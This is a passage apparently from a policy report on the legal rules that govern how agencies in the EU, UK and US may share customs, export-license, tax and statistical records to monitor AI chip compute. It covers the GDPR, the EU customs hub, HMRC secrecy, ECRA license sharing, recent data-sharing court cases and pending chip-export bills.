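In *Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (2022), the Court of Justice considered the Latvian tax authority's demand for data from a private company's website where people advertised used cars. The data included the sellers' telephone numbers. The authority asked for seven weeks of advertisements and, if it could not regain direct access to the data, for new information every month with no end date.

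The Court held that the GDPR applied to the demand. According to eucrim's *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests*, a tax authority may require an online business to supply information about taxpayers, but only if the data is necessary for a specific purpose and covers no more time than that purpose strictly requires. These limits apply even when a statute authorizes the demand. Horten's *EU judgment Tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls*, a law firm's summary, notes that the authority may not collect personal data in a "general and undifferentiated" way.

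The ruling matters beyond tax. *Data-driven Public Administration and the GDPR* (Mikiver and Siitam, 2024) discusses it as a case about public administrations' requests to the private sector in general. A compute monitor that demanded a monthly list of every individual with a cloud account would have trouble showing that it needed every name. It could more easily justify a demand limited to people who rented large amounts of computing power during a stated period.

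Such a limit would hinder monitoring only slightly. The threshold in the American rule of November 2026 is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, and few people rent that many in their own names. The GDPR therefore mainly protects the small accounts that matter least to a count of AI compute. It is a bigger obstacle for an investigator who suspects that a company has split a large rental among many personal accounts.

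### Recent amendments and the US Privacy Act

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One would clarify that reusing personal data for statistics or scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, so the test in Article 6(4) would not be needed. Under another, information would not count as personal data for an organization that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if someone else could. That would make it easier to give coded customer records to a monitor that does not have the key. Neither change would extend the GDPR to company data.

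The UK kept its own version, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended it, and the main data-protection changes took effect in February 2026. The Act lists new uses of data that count as compatible with the original purpose without a case-by-case assessment, including uses necessary for public security or for detecting crime. A British investigator therefore has a clearer route than one in the EU to records that name cloud customers, but must still have a legal ground for using the data.

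The US Privacy Act of 1974 protects fewer people. It covers only citizens and permanent residents, and only records that a federal agency retrieves by a person's name or another personal identifier. An agency ordinarily needs written consent to disclose such a record, but not for a "routine use" compatible with its reason for collecting the information. It must first describe the use in the Federal Register and allow 30 days for comment. The compatibility requirement resembles the GDPR's, but the agency writes its own list of routine uses and often words them broadly. One federal appeals court has insisted on a concrete connection between the purpose of collecting the information and the purpose of disclosing it. The Commerce Department published its 2009 notice about export declarations under this Act. A compute monitor that needed the names of individual exporters could ask Commerce to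 add a routine use, but it would not need one for records about companies.

### EU rules on company records

EU statistics law protects both companies and people. Under Regulation 223/2009, data is confidential if it identifies a respondent directly or indirectly. Statistical offices may use confidential data they collected for European statistics only for statistical purposes, unless the respondent unambiguously agrees to another use. American statistical law has much the same effect.

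National statistical offices may share confidential data with one another and with Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, when they need it to produce European statistics. A 2024 amendment also lets them request data from private companies under certain conditions. Eurostat could use these powers to estimate the total computing capacity of European data centers. But it could not give the AI Office, which supervises the most capable AI models, a list of their owners, even though both offices belong to the European Commission.

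Customs officials have somewhat more freedom. Article 12 of the Union Customs Code of 2013 requires them to keep confidential information secret unless whoever provided it agrees to its disclosure or a law requires or authorizes it. Another article lets them exchange shipment data with other authorities to reduce risks or combat fraud. A license office investigating diverted chips could use that provision, but an agency that only wanted to count the country's chips would find it harder to identify a risk the data would reduce.

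The European Union's *Regulation* (2026) of September 16, 2026 replaces the Code and creates a central customs database, the EU Customs Data Hub. The regulation entered into force on September 21, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026). But it generally does not apply until 12 months after publication, under the timetable in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency debriefing on the outcome of the trilogue* (2026), so Article 12 should remain the main rule until September 2027.

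National authorities issue European export licenses under Regulation 2021/821, which controls "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. When one authority refuses a license, it informs the others, and they must consult it before approving an essentially identical sale. Licensing offices therefore regularly exchange information about particular transactions. The Commission also publishes an annual report with the number and value of licenses by type of goods and destination, though governments may protect commercially sensitive details.

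European license files would give a poor picture of where AI chips are. Most dual-use goods can move between EU countries without a license, and imports from Taiwan do not need an EU export license. Customs declarations are more useful for counting chips that arrive from outside the EU.

### Who could use the EU customs hub

Today each member state runs its own customs systems alongside some shared ones. The hub would eventually hold customs data for the whole EU, so a single search could find every declared import under a tariff number. However, it would not be possible to tell from the number alone which servers contained AI chips.

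The Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026) limits each authority to specified uses. The Council settled the position in August, a month before the Code's adoption.

| Authority | Permitted use of hub data | Could it count AI chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Customs authorities | Customs law, risk checks and other laws they apply | Only as part of that work |
| European Commission | Several purposes, including sanctions, crisis management and official statistics | Yes, for official statistics |
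| National statistical offices | European and national official statistics | Yes |
| Tax authorities | Duties, fees and taxes connected with the goods | No |
| Market surveillance authorities | Product safety and other rules on placing products on the market | Probably not |
| Europol, the EU police agency | Tasks related to customs matters, on request | No, but it could help trace smuggled chips |
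| Other national authorities | Data their own law entitles them to obtain, on request | Depends on that law |

The last row would probably apply to a national export-licensing office. The office would have to justify each request and get approval from the customs authorities concerned, and it could receive only what was strictly necessary. But customs officers who suspected a breach of a law they apply would have to tell the responsible authority immediately, even without a request.

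The AI Office has no clear access to the hub for its own purposes. It is part of the Commission, but supervising AI models is not one of the purposes for which the Commission may use the hub. The Commission may clarify or add to these purposes, and it may admit other EU agencies, but in both cases the new use must relate to legislation that customs authorities apply. EU law on general-purpose AI models applies mainly to the companies that develop them, so customs officers have little part in enforcing it.

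Even a complete hub could have gaps. A member state may tag data whose disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Only that state's authorities may then use the data, unless they allow others to. If a defense ministry imported thousands of AI chips, its government could keep the record from Eurostat.

Importers could not fill those gaps by publishing their hub records, because they may use their own data in the hub only to exercise their rights, meet their obligations or demonstrate compliance. As in the United States, a company could still give a researcher its own invoices, unless a contract or another law prevented it.

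From March 2031, outsiders will be able to request aggregate customs data that is not commercially sensitive. They may also request documents from the new EU Customs Authority under the EU's freedom-of-information regulation. That regulation protects commercial interests unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure", a balancing test that Exemption 4 of the US FOIA lacks. A requester who wanted records of one company's chip imports would still have a difficult case.

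The hub will not soon help count business imports of AI servers. Online sellers shipping to consumers must start using it in July 2028. Other companies may join from March 2031 and must do so from March 2034. Until then, the Commission and the EU Customs Authority may use data from the existing shared systems for many of the same purposes, while national authorities continue to rely on national systems.

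### Customs and statistical secrecy in the UK

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) holds British customs records. Section 18 of the Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005 forbids HMRC officials to disclose information that HMRC holds in connection with any of its functions. The ban covers harmless details about a company as well as its secrets. An official who unlawfully reveals information about an identifiable person or company can go to prison for up to two years.

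HMRC may disclose information to carry out its own functions, but the UK Supreme Court has read that exception narrowly. In *Ingenious Media* (2016), a senior HMRC official had spoken to two journalists off the record about a businessman's film investment schemes. HMRC argued that good relations with the press helped it collect tax. The Court held that this did not justify revealing confidential information about a taxpayer.

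The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, would have a similar difficulty. Knowing who imports AI servers might help the institute, but it would not obviously help HMRC collect duties or enforce export controls. HMRC could still share this information if the companies consented or another statute permitted it. The Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 is such a statute for the intelligence services. It lets anyone give them information for their work, regardless of other restrictions, so GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, could receive import records that the institute could not.

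The Digital Economy Act 2017 created several "gateways", or legal permissions for public bodies to share information. The public services gateway concerns the well-being of individuals and households, and others concern debt owed to public bodies and fraud against them. None of these covers monitoring AI compute.

Two other parts of the 2017 Act are more useful. HMRC may disclose information that does not identify anyone if it considers this to be in the public interest, so it could give the institute a monthly total of imported servers. Public bodies may also give accredited researchers data for approved projects after removing details that identify a person or company. Removing those details is harder with AI compute than with most subjects, because the size of a very large order can reveal the buyer even without the name.

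The Act also lets the UK's main statistical agency, the Office for National Statistics, require public bodies and larger businesses to provide information it needs for its statistical work. The agency could use this power to ask data center operators how many AI chips they have, which would make a new compute survey easier to start than in the United States.

Section 39 of the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 restricts disclosure of the answers. It protects "personal information", which, unlike "personal data" under the GDPR, includes information about companies. A chip count that identified a data center operator would therefore be confidential.

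The British rule has exceptions that its American counterparts lack. Officials may disclose statistical information for a criminal investigation or, in the interests of national security, to an intelligence service. The agency does not have to use these exceptions, but because of them British respondents have a weaker legal guarantee of confidentiality than American companies have under CIPSEA.

### Britain's public list of importers

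Every month HMRC publishes the names and addresses of companies that import goods, by product code. The Finance Act 1988 authorizes this, so section 18 does not prevent it. In the United States, the court in *Gilda* allowed CBP to withhold such names.

The British list does not show how much each company imported or what it paid. If a London company imported 100 AI servers, an outsider could find its name under the code for computer processing units, alongside companies that had imported ordinary machines. A public American ship manifest, by contrast, can show the packages but not the importer.

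An outsider could learn more by combining the list with published trade statistics. If only one company appeared under a code in a given month, the country's total imports under that code would be that company's, unless HMRC had suppressed the figure. This would rarely work for AI servers under the current codes, which are too broad. A new code limited to AI servers would make the list much more revealing.

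### Transfers to another government

These laws are much more likely to allow records to be sent abroad for a smuggling investigation than for a count of chips. The current EU Customs Code lets customs authorities send confidential information abroad for customs cooperation if an international agreement or EU trade legislation provides for it. The EU has had a customs agreement with the United States since 1997. If American investigators suspected that someone had smuggled servers to China through Frankfurt, CBP could ask German customs for the import declaration. CAISI could not easily use the same agreement to find out how many chips German companies own.

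The new Code will keep this basic limit. It will allow systematic and automated exchanges with foreign authorities, including non-customs authorities, but only for customs cooperation. It will also bar companies from supplying services to the hub if foreign laws could force them to hand over its data. The US government therefore should not be able to get around the Code by serving a court order on an American cloud provider.

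EU export-control law encourages governments to exchange information with countries outside the EU but does not clearly authorize them to send a particular company's license file. EU statistics law does not provide for sending identifiable survey answers to a foreign monitor. If the records name individuals, the GDPR adds conditions for sending personal data abroad, though a monitor interested only in companies can avoid those conditions by asking the sender to remove the names.

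HMRC may give information to a foreign public body to prevent or detect crime, where an international agreement on the movement of goods requires it. A separate 2001 law lets HMRC assist criminal investigations abroad. Section 39's exception for criminal investigations also covers foreign ones, so an American prosecutor could lawfully receive even British survey answers. None of these provisions covers a foreign agency that wants to estimate the UK's AI compute but suspects no crime.

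Under American law, foreign governments ordinarily cannot get official export declarations either. To count lawfully owned chips, a foreign monitor would mostly depend on published totals and information that companies chose to provide. It could also download the British list of importers without needing permission, but it would then have to find out which of those companies had bought AI servers and how many.

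## Sharing arrangements that existing law allows

Foreign governments mostly have to rely on published totals, but a US federal unit can sign an agreement for copies of another agency's records, lend staff to that agency, or ask it to do the analysis. These arrangements need approval from particular officials but no new legislation. Several court rulings from 2025 and 2026 went against agencies that had some legal power to share data but used it carelessly.

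### A written agreement with BIS

A unit such as CAISI could ask BIS for a defined set of license files, for example every AI chip license for Malaysia in 2026. The legal basis would be ECRA's case-by-case clause, with section 3510 as a second ground. ECRA doesn't specify which official must approve the sharing, so the natural signatories to an agreement are the under secretary who runs BIS and the head of the receiving unit. The agreement should record why BIS treated the whole set as one case.

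Executive Order 12981, the 1995 order on license reviews, supports that treatment. It also requires agencies to answer one another's requests for "historical information relating to past license applications", and to do so "on a case-by-case basis". Each case in the order is a request, which can cover many applications. Congress may have borrowed the phrase when it wrote ECRA in 2018. The order, reproduced in the U.S. Code, extends to successors of the 1979 export law, so it probably still applies. But it covers only past applications, so it doesn't help a unit that wants to receive records of new licenses automatically.

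ECRA's text also lends a little support to sharing. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires enforcement agencies to consult regularly with the heads of other agencies that obtain license information, which suggests that Congress expected some of those agencies to have a continuing interest in the files.

BIS could take many of the terms from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data-access template. Under that template, only people named in an attachment may see the data, and they may not pass it on, even orally. The recipient can't subcontract the work. It must immediately report any suspected breach and any subpoena or other demand for the data, and it must allow inspections. Access ends on a fixed date unless BLS extends it. BIS would have to change the clause on use, since the template permits only statistical work and CAISI would want to assess particular companies. It would also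 need to add a clause letting analysts refer suspicious buyers to BIS's investigators.

The penalties are harder to copy. People who misuse the labor data face prison because CIPSEA makes it a crime, and agencies can't create a crime by agreement. A BIS agreement would instead depend on the Trade Secrets Act and on the duties that section 3510 passes to the receiving agency's staff. That is a good reason to cite section 3510 even if BIS relies mainly on ECRA.

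The main weakness of this arrangement is that BIS can withdraw from it. In a February 2026 case about tax records, the federal appeals court in Washington called a memorandum between two agencies a "nonbinding policy statement" (D.C. Circuit, 2026). CAISI would be unwise to build a permanent monitoring program on files it receives under such a memorandum.

### Approval to use export declarations

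A federal agency needs a different approval to use export declarations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 30.60 Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, the Commerce Secretary or the Census Bureau's director can authorize that use. The agency would then have to follow the bureau's limits on publishing the information or sharing it further.

The applicant must also have its own legal authority for the work. BIS can cite ECRA, but CAISI would have to show that the laws governing its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, authorize it to track foreign buyers. This is probably the hardest part of CAISI's application.

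CAISI has one advantage over a unit in another department because it belongs to the Commerce Department, as do BIS and the Census Bureau. One Secretary could therefore settle a disagreement among them and approve access to both license files and declarations. The Secretary could not approve access to the Census Bureau's survey answers, because section 9 of title 13 binds the Secretary too.

### Staff on loan

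A monitoring unit can also send an analyst to work at the agency that holds the records. Under 5 U.S.C. 3341, the head of a department can detail employees from one of its bureaus to another by written order, for renewable periods of up to 120 days. A CAISI analyst on detail to BIS could read license files and help with BIS's own work, such as choosing which data centers to inspect.

The Export Enforcement Coordination Center is a permanent sharing arrangement. President Obama created it by executive order in 2010, and the Department of Homeland Security runs and pays for it. The director comes from Homeland Security, and the two deputies come from the Commerce and Justice departments. The Director of National Intelligence supplies a liaison. The order encourages participating agencies to lend employees free of charge.

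The Center's staff coordinate investigations and resolve conflicts between agencies pursuing the same target. They also pass information between investigators and intelligence agencies and act as the main point of contact between enforcement and licensing officials. Tracing chips from a Malaysian reseller to China would fit well with this work, but counting lawfully owned chips would not, because the order is about violations of export law. The order also calls for government-wide statistics on enforcement cases, but not on shipments.

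Because Obama's order applies "consistent with applicable law", it gave the Center no new right to see records. A detailed employee can see only what the law already lets the host agency show them. The same limit applies within Commerce. If the CAISI analyst copies license data to send back to CAISI, BIS has in effect shared its files and needs the same approval as before. A detail works best when the analyst does work for the host and brings back only results that the host has cleared.

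### Sending questions instead of files

CAISI may be able to get what it needs by sending BIS a question instead of requesting the files. For example, it could ask how much computing power BIS licensed to Malaysian data centers in each quarter, and BIS could work out the answer. BIS is allowed to analyze its own records, so the legal question is whether it may share the result. A total drawn from dozens of companies' licenses reveals little about any one of them. If CAISI asks about a single operator, however, the answer is licensing information, and BIS should approve its release under the case-by-case clause.

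BIS could approve each question by letter. The Census Bureau already prefers to supply totals from export declarations when they would meet an agency's needs. CAISI could use the answers in its own assessments but should get written permission before publishing them.

CAISI can't check records it never receives, so it could miss a BIS analyst's mistake. For example, the license for the 500 servers lists 500 units, each with eight chips. An analyst who took "units" to mean chips would count 500 chips instead of 4,000. CAISI could reduce this risk by writing the program itself, testing it on invented records and asking BIS to run it on the real ones. It should also ask for a few figures that would expose an error, such as the average price per chip, which would look plausible at $37,500 but obviously wrong at $300,000.

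This is the route to try first when the monitor knows exactly what to ask. It works poorly for open-ended investigation, where the useful clue may be a name nobody thought to search for.

### Linked records at a statistical agency

The Census Bureau could link the export declarations, import entries and survey responses it already has with BIS license files, and publish the totals. To get the license files, it would sign an agreement with BIS that cites ECRA and section 3581, which requires agencies to make data available to statistical agencies where practicable.

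Because an export declaration cites the license number, the bureau could calculate what share of licensed AI chips had left US ports each quarter. That figure would help people interpret license approvals like those the House committee published for China, although it would exclude chips shipped directly from Taiwan.

BIS could read the published share but could not find out which exporters accounted for it, because the linked file would contain protected survey answers. The bureau could avoid that problem by linking only the license files and declarations. It would still have to withhold any total that revealed one seller's business, and the risk of such totals is serious because Nvidia leads the market.

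### The 2025 order on information silos

*Executive Order 14243* (Trump, 2025) directed agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified agency records. It covers sharing records between agencies and consolidating them, but it does not let a compute monitor skip the required approvals.

The order's purpose is to find and eliminate "waste, fraud, and abuse". Lying on a license application may be fraud, but the order's opening section is about overpayments and duplication within government. Counting lawfully owned AI chips has little to do with any of these.

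The larger obstacle is that a president can't repeal a statute by order. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman needed authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize the country's steel mills, and had it from neither. Trump's order reflects this limit by requiring access only "to the maximum extent consistent with law".

The phrase "case-by-case" appears in both the 1995 order on license reviews and ECRA. Trump's order supersedes earlier executive orders that obstruct the sharing it covers, so it could override the phrase in the 1995 order for that purpose. It can't override the phrase in ECRA or the restrictions on survey answers, because those are statutory.

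The order has more effect on an agency's internal guidance. It gave agency heads 30 days to rescind or modify guidance that prevented sharing, which could include the Census Bureau's 2007 guidelines on export declarations. Agency heads were only to review regulations, such as section 30.60, and recommend changes. The bureau amended section 30.60 that August and kept the requirement that other agencies obtain authorization.

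A December 2025 bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), would write the order into statute, which suggests that the order does not already have the force of statute.

### Tax, Medicaid and citizenship data in court

The best-documented dispute over a bulk transfer began when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. Section 6103 of the tax code allows the IRS to disclose addresses for criminal investigations unrelated to tax, but the request must include each person's name and address. The IRS may give the information only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or proceeding.

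The courts treated the agreement and its execution differently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused in February 2026 to block sharing under the agreement. The challengers had argued that Congress never meant the provision to be used for collecting addresses on a mass scale, but the judges found no such limit in the text.

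In September, another panel of the same court upheld an injunction against the procedure that the IRS had actually used. IRS staff had supplied 47,289 addresses, about 90% of them by matching names and taxpayer numbers without checking the address that ICE had provided. Entries in the address field needed only five or nine digits where the zip code would go, and some read "Unknown Address". The IRS estimated that ICE's entries were incomplete or insufficient for fewer than 5% of the people whose addresses it disclosed. But the court held that the procedure probably broke the law because it did not require ICE to submit an address.

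The second fault concerned who received the data. The government told the trial judge that a single ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses. The judge read the phrase "personally and directly engaged" to exclude someone who merely relays information, and the appeals court agreed that the procedure failed to limit disclosure to the right people. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the judges also criticized handling records automatically without individual review. They warned that officials could face civil and criminal penalties for willful violations.

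A third fault was that the IRS did not explain its change of policy. In *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025), the trial judge found that the agency had abandoned strict confidentiality without acknowledging the change or considering the people who had relied on the old policy.

Both sides of the argument over ECRA's case-by-case clause can use these decisions. A monitor can cite the February ruling to argue that a large batch is lawful if the statute sets no size limit, while BIS can cite the September ruling to argue that courts will enforce any conditions the statute contains, even when that slows an automated system. A sensible agreement would satisfy both sides by defining the batch, having a BIS official review it before release and naming the analysts who receive it.

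A court can also stop a recipient from using data it already has. In February 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts barred ICE and its parent department from viewing or using the tax information they had received. The government appealed, and the appeals court scheduled argument for October 7, 2026. A compute monitor under a similar order might have to withdraw estimates built on the disputed records, so it should keep the data from each source separable.

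The Medicaid cases show how an agency can repair a faulty data transfer. The Department of Health and Human Services had given immigration authorities data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. In August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria found nothing categorically unlawful about such sharing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. But he blocked it because the agencies had changed a longstanding policy without a reasoned process. In his order, *CA v. HHS* (2025), he faulted them for ignoring the states, doctors and patients who had relied on the old assurances.

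The Washington Times (2025) reported that the same judge let the agencies share basic information that December, after they had explained themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data* lists six permitted fields, including address, date of birth and immigration status. Chhabria blocked the sharing of any other data because the new policies did not make clear what that data would include. CAISI could avoid a similar problem by asking BIS for chip model, quantity and end user instead of "license data".

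The third dispute concerned a Homeland Security database called SAVE, which officials use to check people's immigration status. After a different executive order from March 2025, the department connected it to Social Security records so that states could check voters' citizenship. The two agencies signed a letter agreement on May 15 and launched the expanded system a week later, without first publishing the notice that the Privacy Act requires. In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set the expanded system aside in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found violations of the Privacy Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and a confidentiality provision in the Social Security Act.

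On September 25, the Supreme Court suspended that ruling until the appeals are over, with three justices dissenting (*Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, 2026). In *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges*, Knutson (2026) quotes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's view that "nothing" authorizes the modified system or overrides the privacy statutes. For now, SAVE shows that an agency may be able to keep a disputed database running for months or years while judges consider it.

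Most compute records concern companies, so the Privacy Act and the tax code rarely apply. An agency's duty to explain a change of policy is more relevant. If CBP started sending import entries to CAISI after decades of telling importers that it protected those records, importers could argue that they had relied on that policy. Companies would have a harder time challenging the sharing of license files, because ECRA exempts functions carried out under it from the Administrative Procedure Act. BIS might weaken that defense if it relied on section 3510 alone, since a company could then argue that BIS was not acting under ECRA, so citing both laws would again be safer.

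### The 500 servers, user by user

The table applies these rules to the hypothetical sale of 500 servers to Malaysia. In this example, each user wants the individual record for its ordinary work, and only BIS suspects a crime.

| User and purpose | License file | Export declarations | Import entry | Advance air cargo data | Seller's answer to a Census survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, tracing diversion | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with CBP's approval | Allowed with CBP's approval | Barred |
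| CAISI, estimating what the buyer could train | Allowed with BIS's approval | Allowed with approval from the Commerce Secretary or Census director | Allowed with CBP's approval | Barred | Barred |
| Census Bureau, compiling totals | Allowed with BIS's approval | Allowed | Allowed | Barred | Allowed |
| Congressional committee, reviewing BIS's decisions | Allowed at the request of the chair or ranking member | Allowed with a committee subpoena | Allowed with a committee subpoena | Allowed with a committee subpoena | Barred |
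| Outside forecasting group, counting chips | Barred unless the Commerce Secretary makes a national interest determination | Barred unless the Commerce Secretary makes a national interest determination | Barred | Allowed with the data owner's written consent | Barred |

A few cells in the table are less certain than they look. CBP might agree that CAISI's work counts as cargo security, which would give CAISI access to the air cargo data, but that reading would stretch the Trade Act. No court has decided whether a committee can subpoena individual survey answers. A committee subpoena for the air cargo data could also meet resistance, because the Trade Act limits how officials may use the data.

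With three approvals, CAISI could trace the servers into and out of Los Angeles, but the license file alone would be enough to roughly estimate what the operator could train.

The Census Bureau can assemble the fullest account with the fewest approvals. It could match the license to the declarations and subtract the 4,000 chips from an estimate of the American stock. But it could tell CAISI only the resulting total, and only if that total did not reveal the seller's business.

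### What an outside forecasting group could receive

An outside group could see some individual records if an agency hired it. For example, BIS could contract with the group to help estimate how many licensed chips had reached each country, and the group's analysts would work on the files under BIS's direction. Disclosure to a contractor doing BIS's own work is probably not the "public disclosure" that ECRA forbids. The group could not add the data to its own published estimates unless BIS cleared the results.

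BIS would also need the Census Bureau's agreement before showing the group its copies of the declarations. Section 30.60 evidently allows for contractors with access, because it expressly makes them liable for civil penalties if they disclose declarations without authority. The contract should also set its own penalties for leaks of license data, because the Trade Secrets Act may not cover every employee of a contractor.

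After the BIS contract ends, an analyst who has seen the buyers' names can't forget them when making the next public forecast, and other people may suspect that the forecast draws on secret data. A group that sells forecasts to investors would have a clear conflict of interest, and would at least need to keep the analysts on the BIS contract away from its commercial work.

Statistical agencies offer a more established arrangement. CIPSEA lets agencies appoint employees of private organizations, academics, independent researchers and contractors as agents, provided these agents do statistical work under an official's control. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics template, neither side pays the other, and the institution must make reasonable efforts to publish its findings. The results are in the public domain, so a rival group could use them as soon as they appeared. This arrangement suits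 a nonprofit or a university better than a company that hopes to sell what it learns.

For most groups, asking an agency to check their work would be easier than getting their own access to the records. Suppose a group estimates that American data centers hold 6 million AI chips, and the Census Bureau finds from its linked records that the true number is 5 million. The bureau could report that the estimate was 20% too high, but anyone could then divide 6 million by 1.2 to recover the official total. The bureau should therefore publish the exact error only if it could publish the total itself.

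It could instead say that the estimate was within 25% of the true total. A reader would then know only that the total was between 4.8 million and 8 million. The group would still learn that its method was roughly right, without receiving any company's records.

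## Changes in the law that would open the records

Under current law, CAISI can receive license files only as long as BIS agrees to supply them. Nobody in government has a count of the AI chips installed in American data centers. Commerce could improve access to shipment records by rewriting one of its own regulations, but a national chip count would require a new reporting duty. The table ranks the main options from the smallest legal change to the largest.

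| Change | Text to amend | Who must act | What a monitor gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name compute monitoring as an official use of export declarations | Section 30.60 of the Foreign Trade Regulations | Commerce, with Homeland Security and State | Records of AI servers leaving US ports |
| Make a monitoring unit a standing recipient of license files | ECRA, section 1761(h)(3) | Congress | License files and reports as BIS receives them |
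| Require public license totals | ECRA, section 1761(h)(1) | Congress | Quarterly counts by chip type and country |
| Open air manifests | 19 U.S.C. 1431(c) | Congress | Package counts, weights and some names |
| Require a compute report | A new statute, or a rule under the Defense Production Act | Congress, or the President and BIS | Chips installed in the United States |

### A ninth official purpose for export declarations

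None of the eight official purposes in section 30.60 clearly covers estimating what a lawful foreign buyer could train. Commerce could add a ninth that covers the amount, location and ownership of advanced computing equipment. CAISI would then no longer have to argue that a law-abiding Malaysian operator is a threat. But CAISI would still need its own legal authority for the work, which a Commerce regulation can't supply.

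Exporters could object that they filed their declarations under a narrower list of purposes, a serious objection after the recent rulings on tax and Medicaid data. Commerce could answer it by taking comments first, applying the new purpose only to later filings, and limiting it to the control numbers for AI chips. Exporters of those chips already know that criminal investigators can read their declarations, so they would not lose much more privacy. But the change would not help monitor servers shipped directly from Taiwan to a third country.

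### A standing recipient for license files

Congress could end the argument over "case-by-case" by requiring BIS to give a named unit every AI chip license file as it arrives. The new clause should also cover reports of sales that needed no license, because "licensing or enforcement information" may not include them. It should state that it does not limit sharing under other laws. Otherwise, BIS might read the list of recipients as complete and refuse to share records with an agency that could currently use section 3510.

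The best objection applies if Congress names CAISI, which works with AI developers through voluntary agreements. Those developers, or their cloud providers, buy the chips, and a developer might be less willing to submit a model for testing if the testers could also see its suppliers' license files. Congress could reduce this problem by leaving prices out of the feed, separating the analysts from the testing staff, and setting a heavier penalty for leaks than the Trade Secrets Act's maximum of one year in prison. It could also choose a unit that does no testing, though that unit might need time to learn what the chip numbers mean for AI development.

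### The chip bills in the defense package

Congress may amend ECRA within weeks, but mainly to restrict sales to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach three export-control bills to the annual defense bill: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which restricts chipmaking equipment. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) called this his first signal of support. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to this, and they could release the final package within days.

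None of the three was law as of December 5. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but it removed a different chip provision from last year's bill after Nvidia opposed the provision. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place," according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026). The administration could still push for changes.

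The AI OVERWATCH Act offers congressional committees the most. Brian Mast introduced the House version in December 2025, and Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reported that his committee approved it 42–2 despite opposition from White House adviser David Sacks. Senator Jim Banks got his version into the Senate's defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

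The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as Banks introduced it in April, would make BIS send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees a copy of each application and proposed license at least 30 days before approving it. The copy would include the quantity and technical details of the chips, the end user and the license conditions.

The duty covers only buyers that are located or headquartered in China or another "country of concern", or whose ultimate parent is there, so it would not apply to the sale of 500 servers to a Malaysian company. The introduced text also does not give the files to CAISI or the public. As with the annual report under Public Law 119-34, the committees should request the same records themselves before voting to publish any.

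One clause of the bill would require BIS to certify, for each license, that the sale won't harm the American lead over the buyer's country in "total nationally installed processing power capacity" and to send Congress the analysis behind that finding. BIS can't do this properly without estimating how much AI compute each country has, but the bill wouldn't open the survey answers or import entries that could improve the American estimate.

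Another clause would exempt "trusted" American companies from some license requirements for chips they keep under their own control abroad. To qualify, a company could have no more than half of its computing power outside the United States, and it would have to confirm this through a yearly audit or attestation. BIS might learn something about domestic chips this way, although a company could attest that it met this limit without giving its exact American share. But BIS would receive fewer license files. It could probably keep receiving the monthly reports under its November rule, because the clause removes license requirements rather than reporting duties.

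The House version also lets Congress block a license by joint resolution. Representative Darrell Issa objected that "Congress is not a good regulator" and suggested moving the review to the start of the application process so that it would not delay production. Earlier review would also help a monitor because committees would learn of demand sooner, though they would see many orders that BIS later denied or reduced.

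The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) could produce a better record than any license file. As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton, the bill would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. It would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, and to make license holders supply the information. This record could cover chips after delivery and include those shipped directly from Taiwan. It could show whether the 500 servers were still in Malaysia a year later, but not who was renting them.

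Cotton's text does not specify who may see this record. Because it is a freestanding law rather than an amendment to ECRA, it is uncertain whether section 1761(h) would protect the record and whether a committee chair would have a right to it. BIS could argue that the record was part of its licensing work under ECRA. If that argument failed, the Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4 would still keep most of the details from the public, and BIS could share them under section 3510 without the case-by-case limit. Congress could settle this in a sentence or two, preferably before companies start reporting.

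The final version may differ. According to Faisal, it would direct Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Nvidia has already said it will require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use software that can track processors for US government audits. A company's own tracking system could supply the data, but the government would still need a rule on who could use the data.

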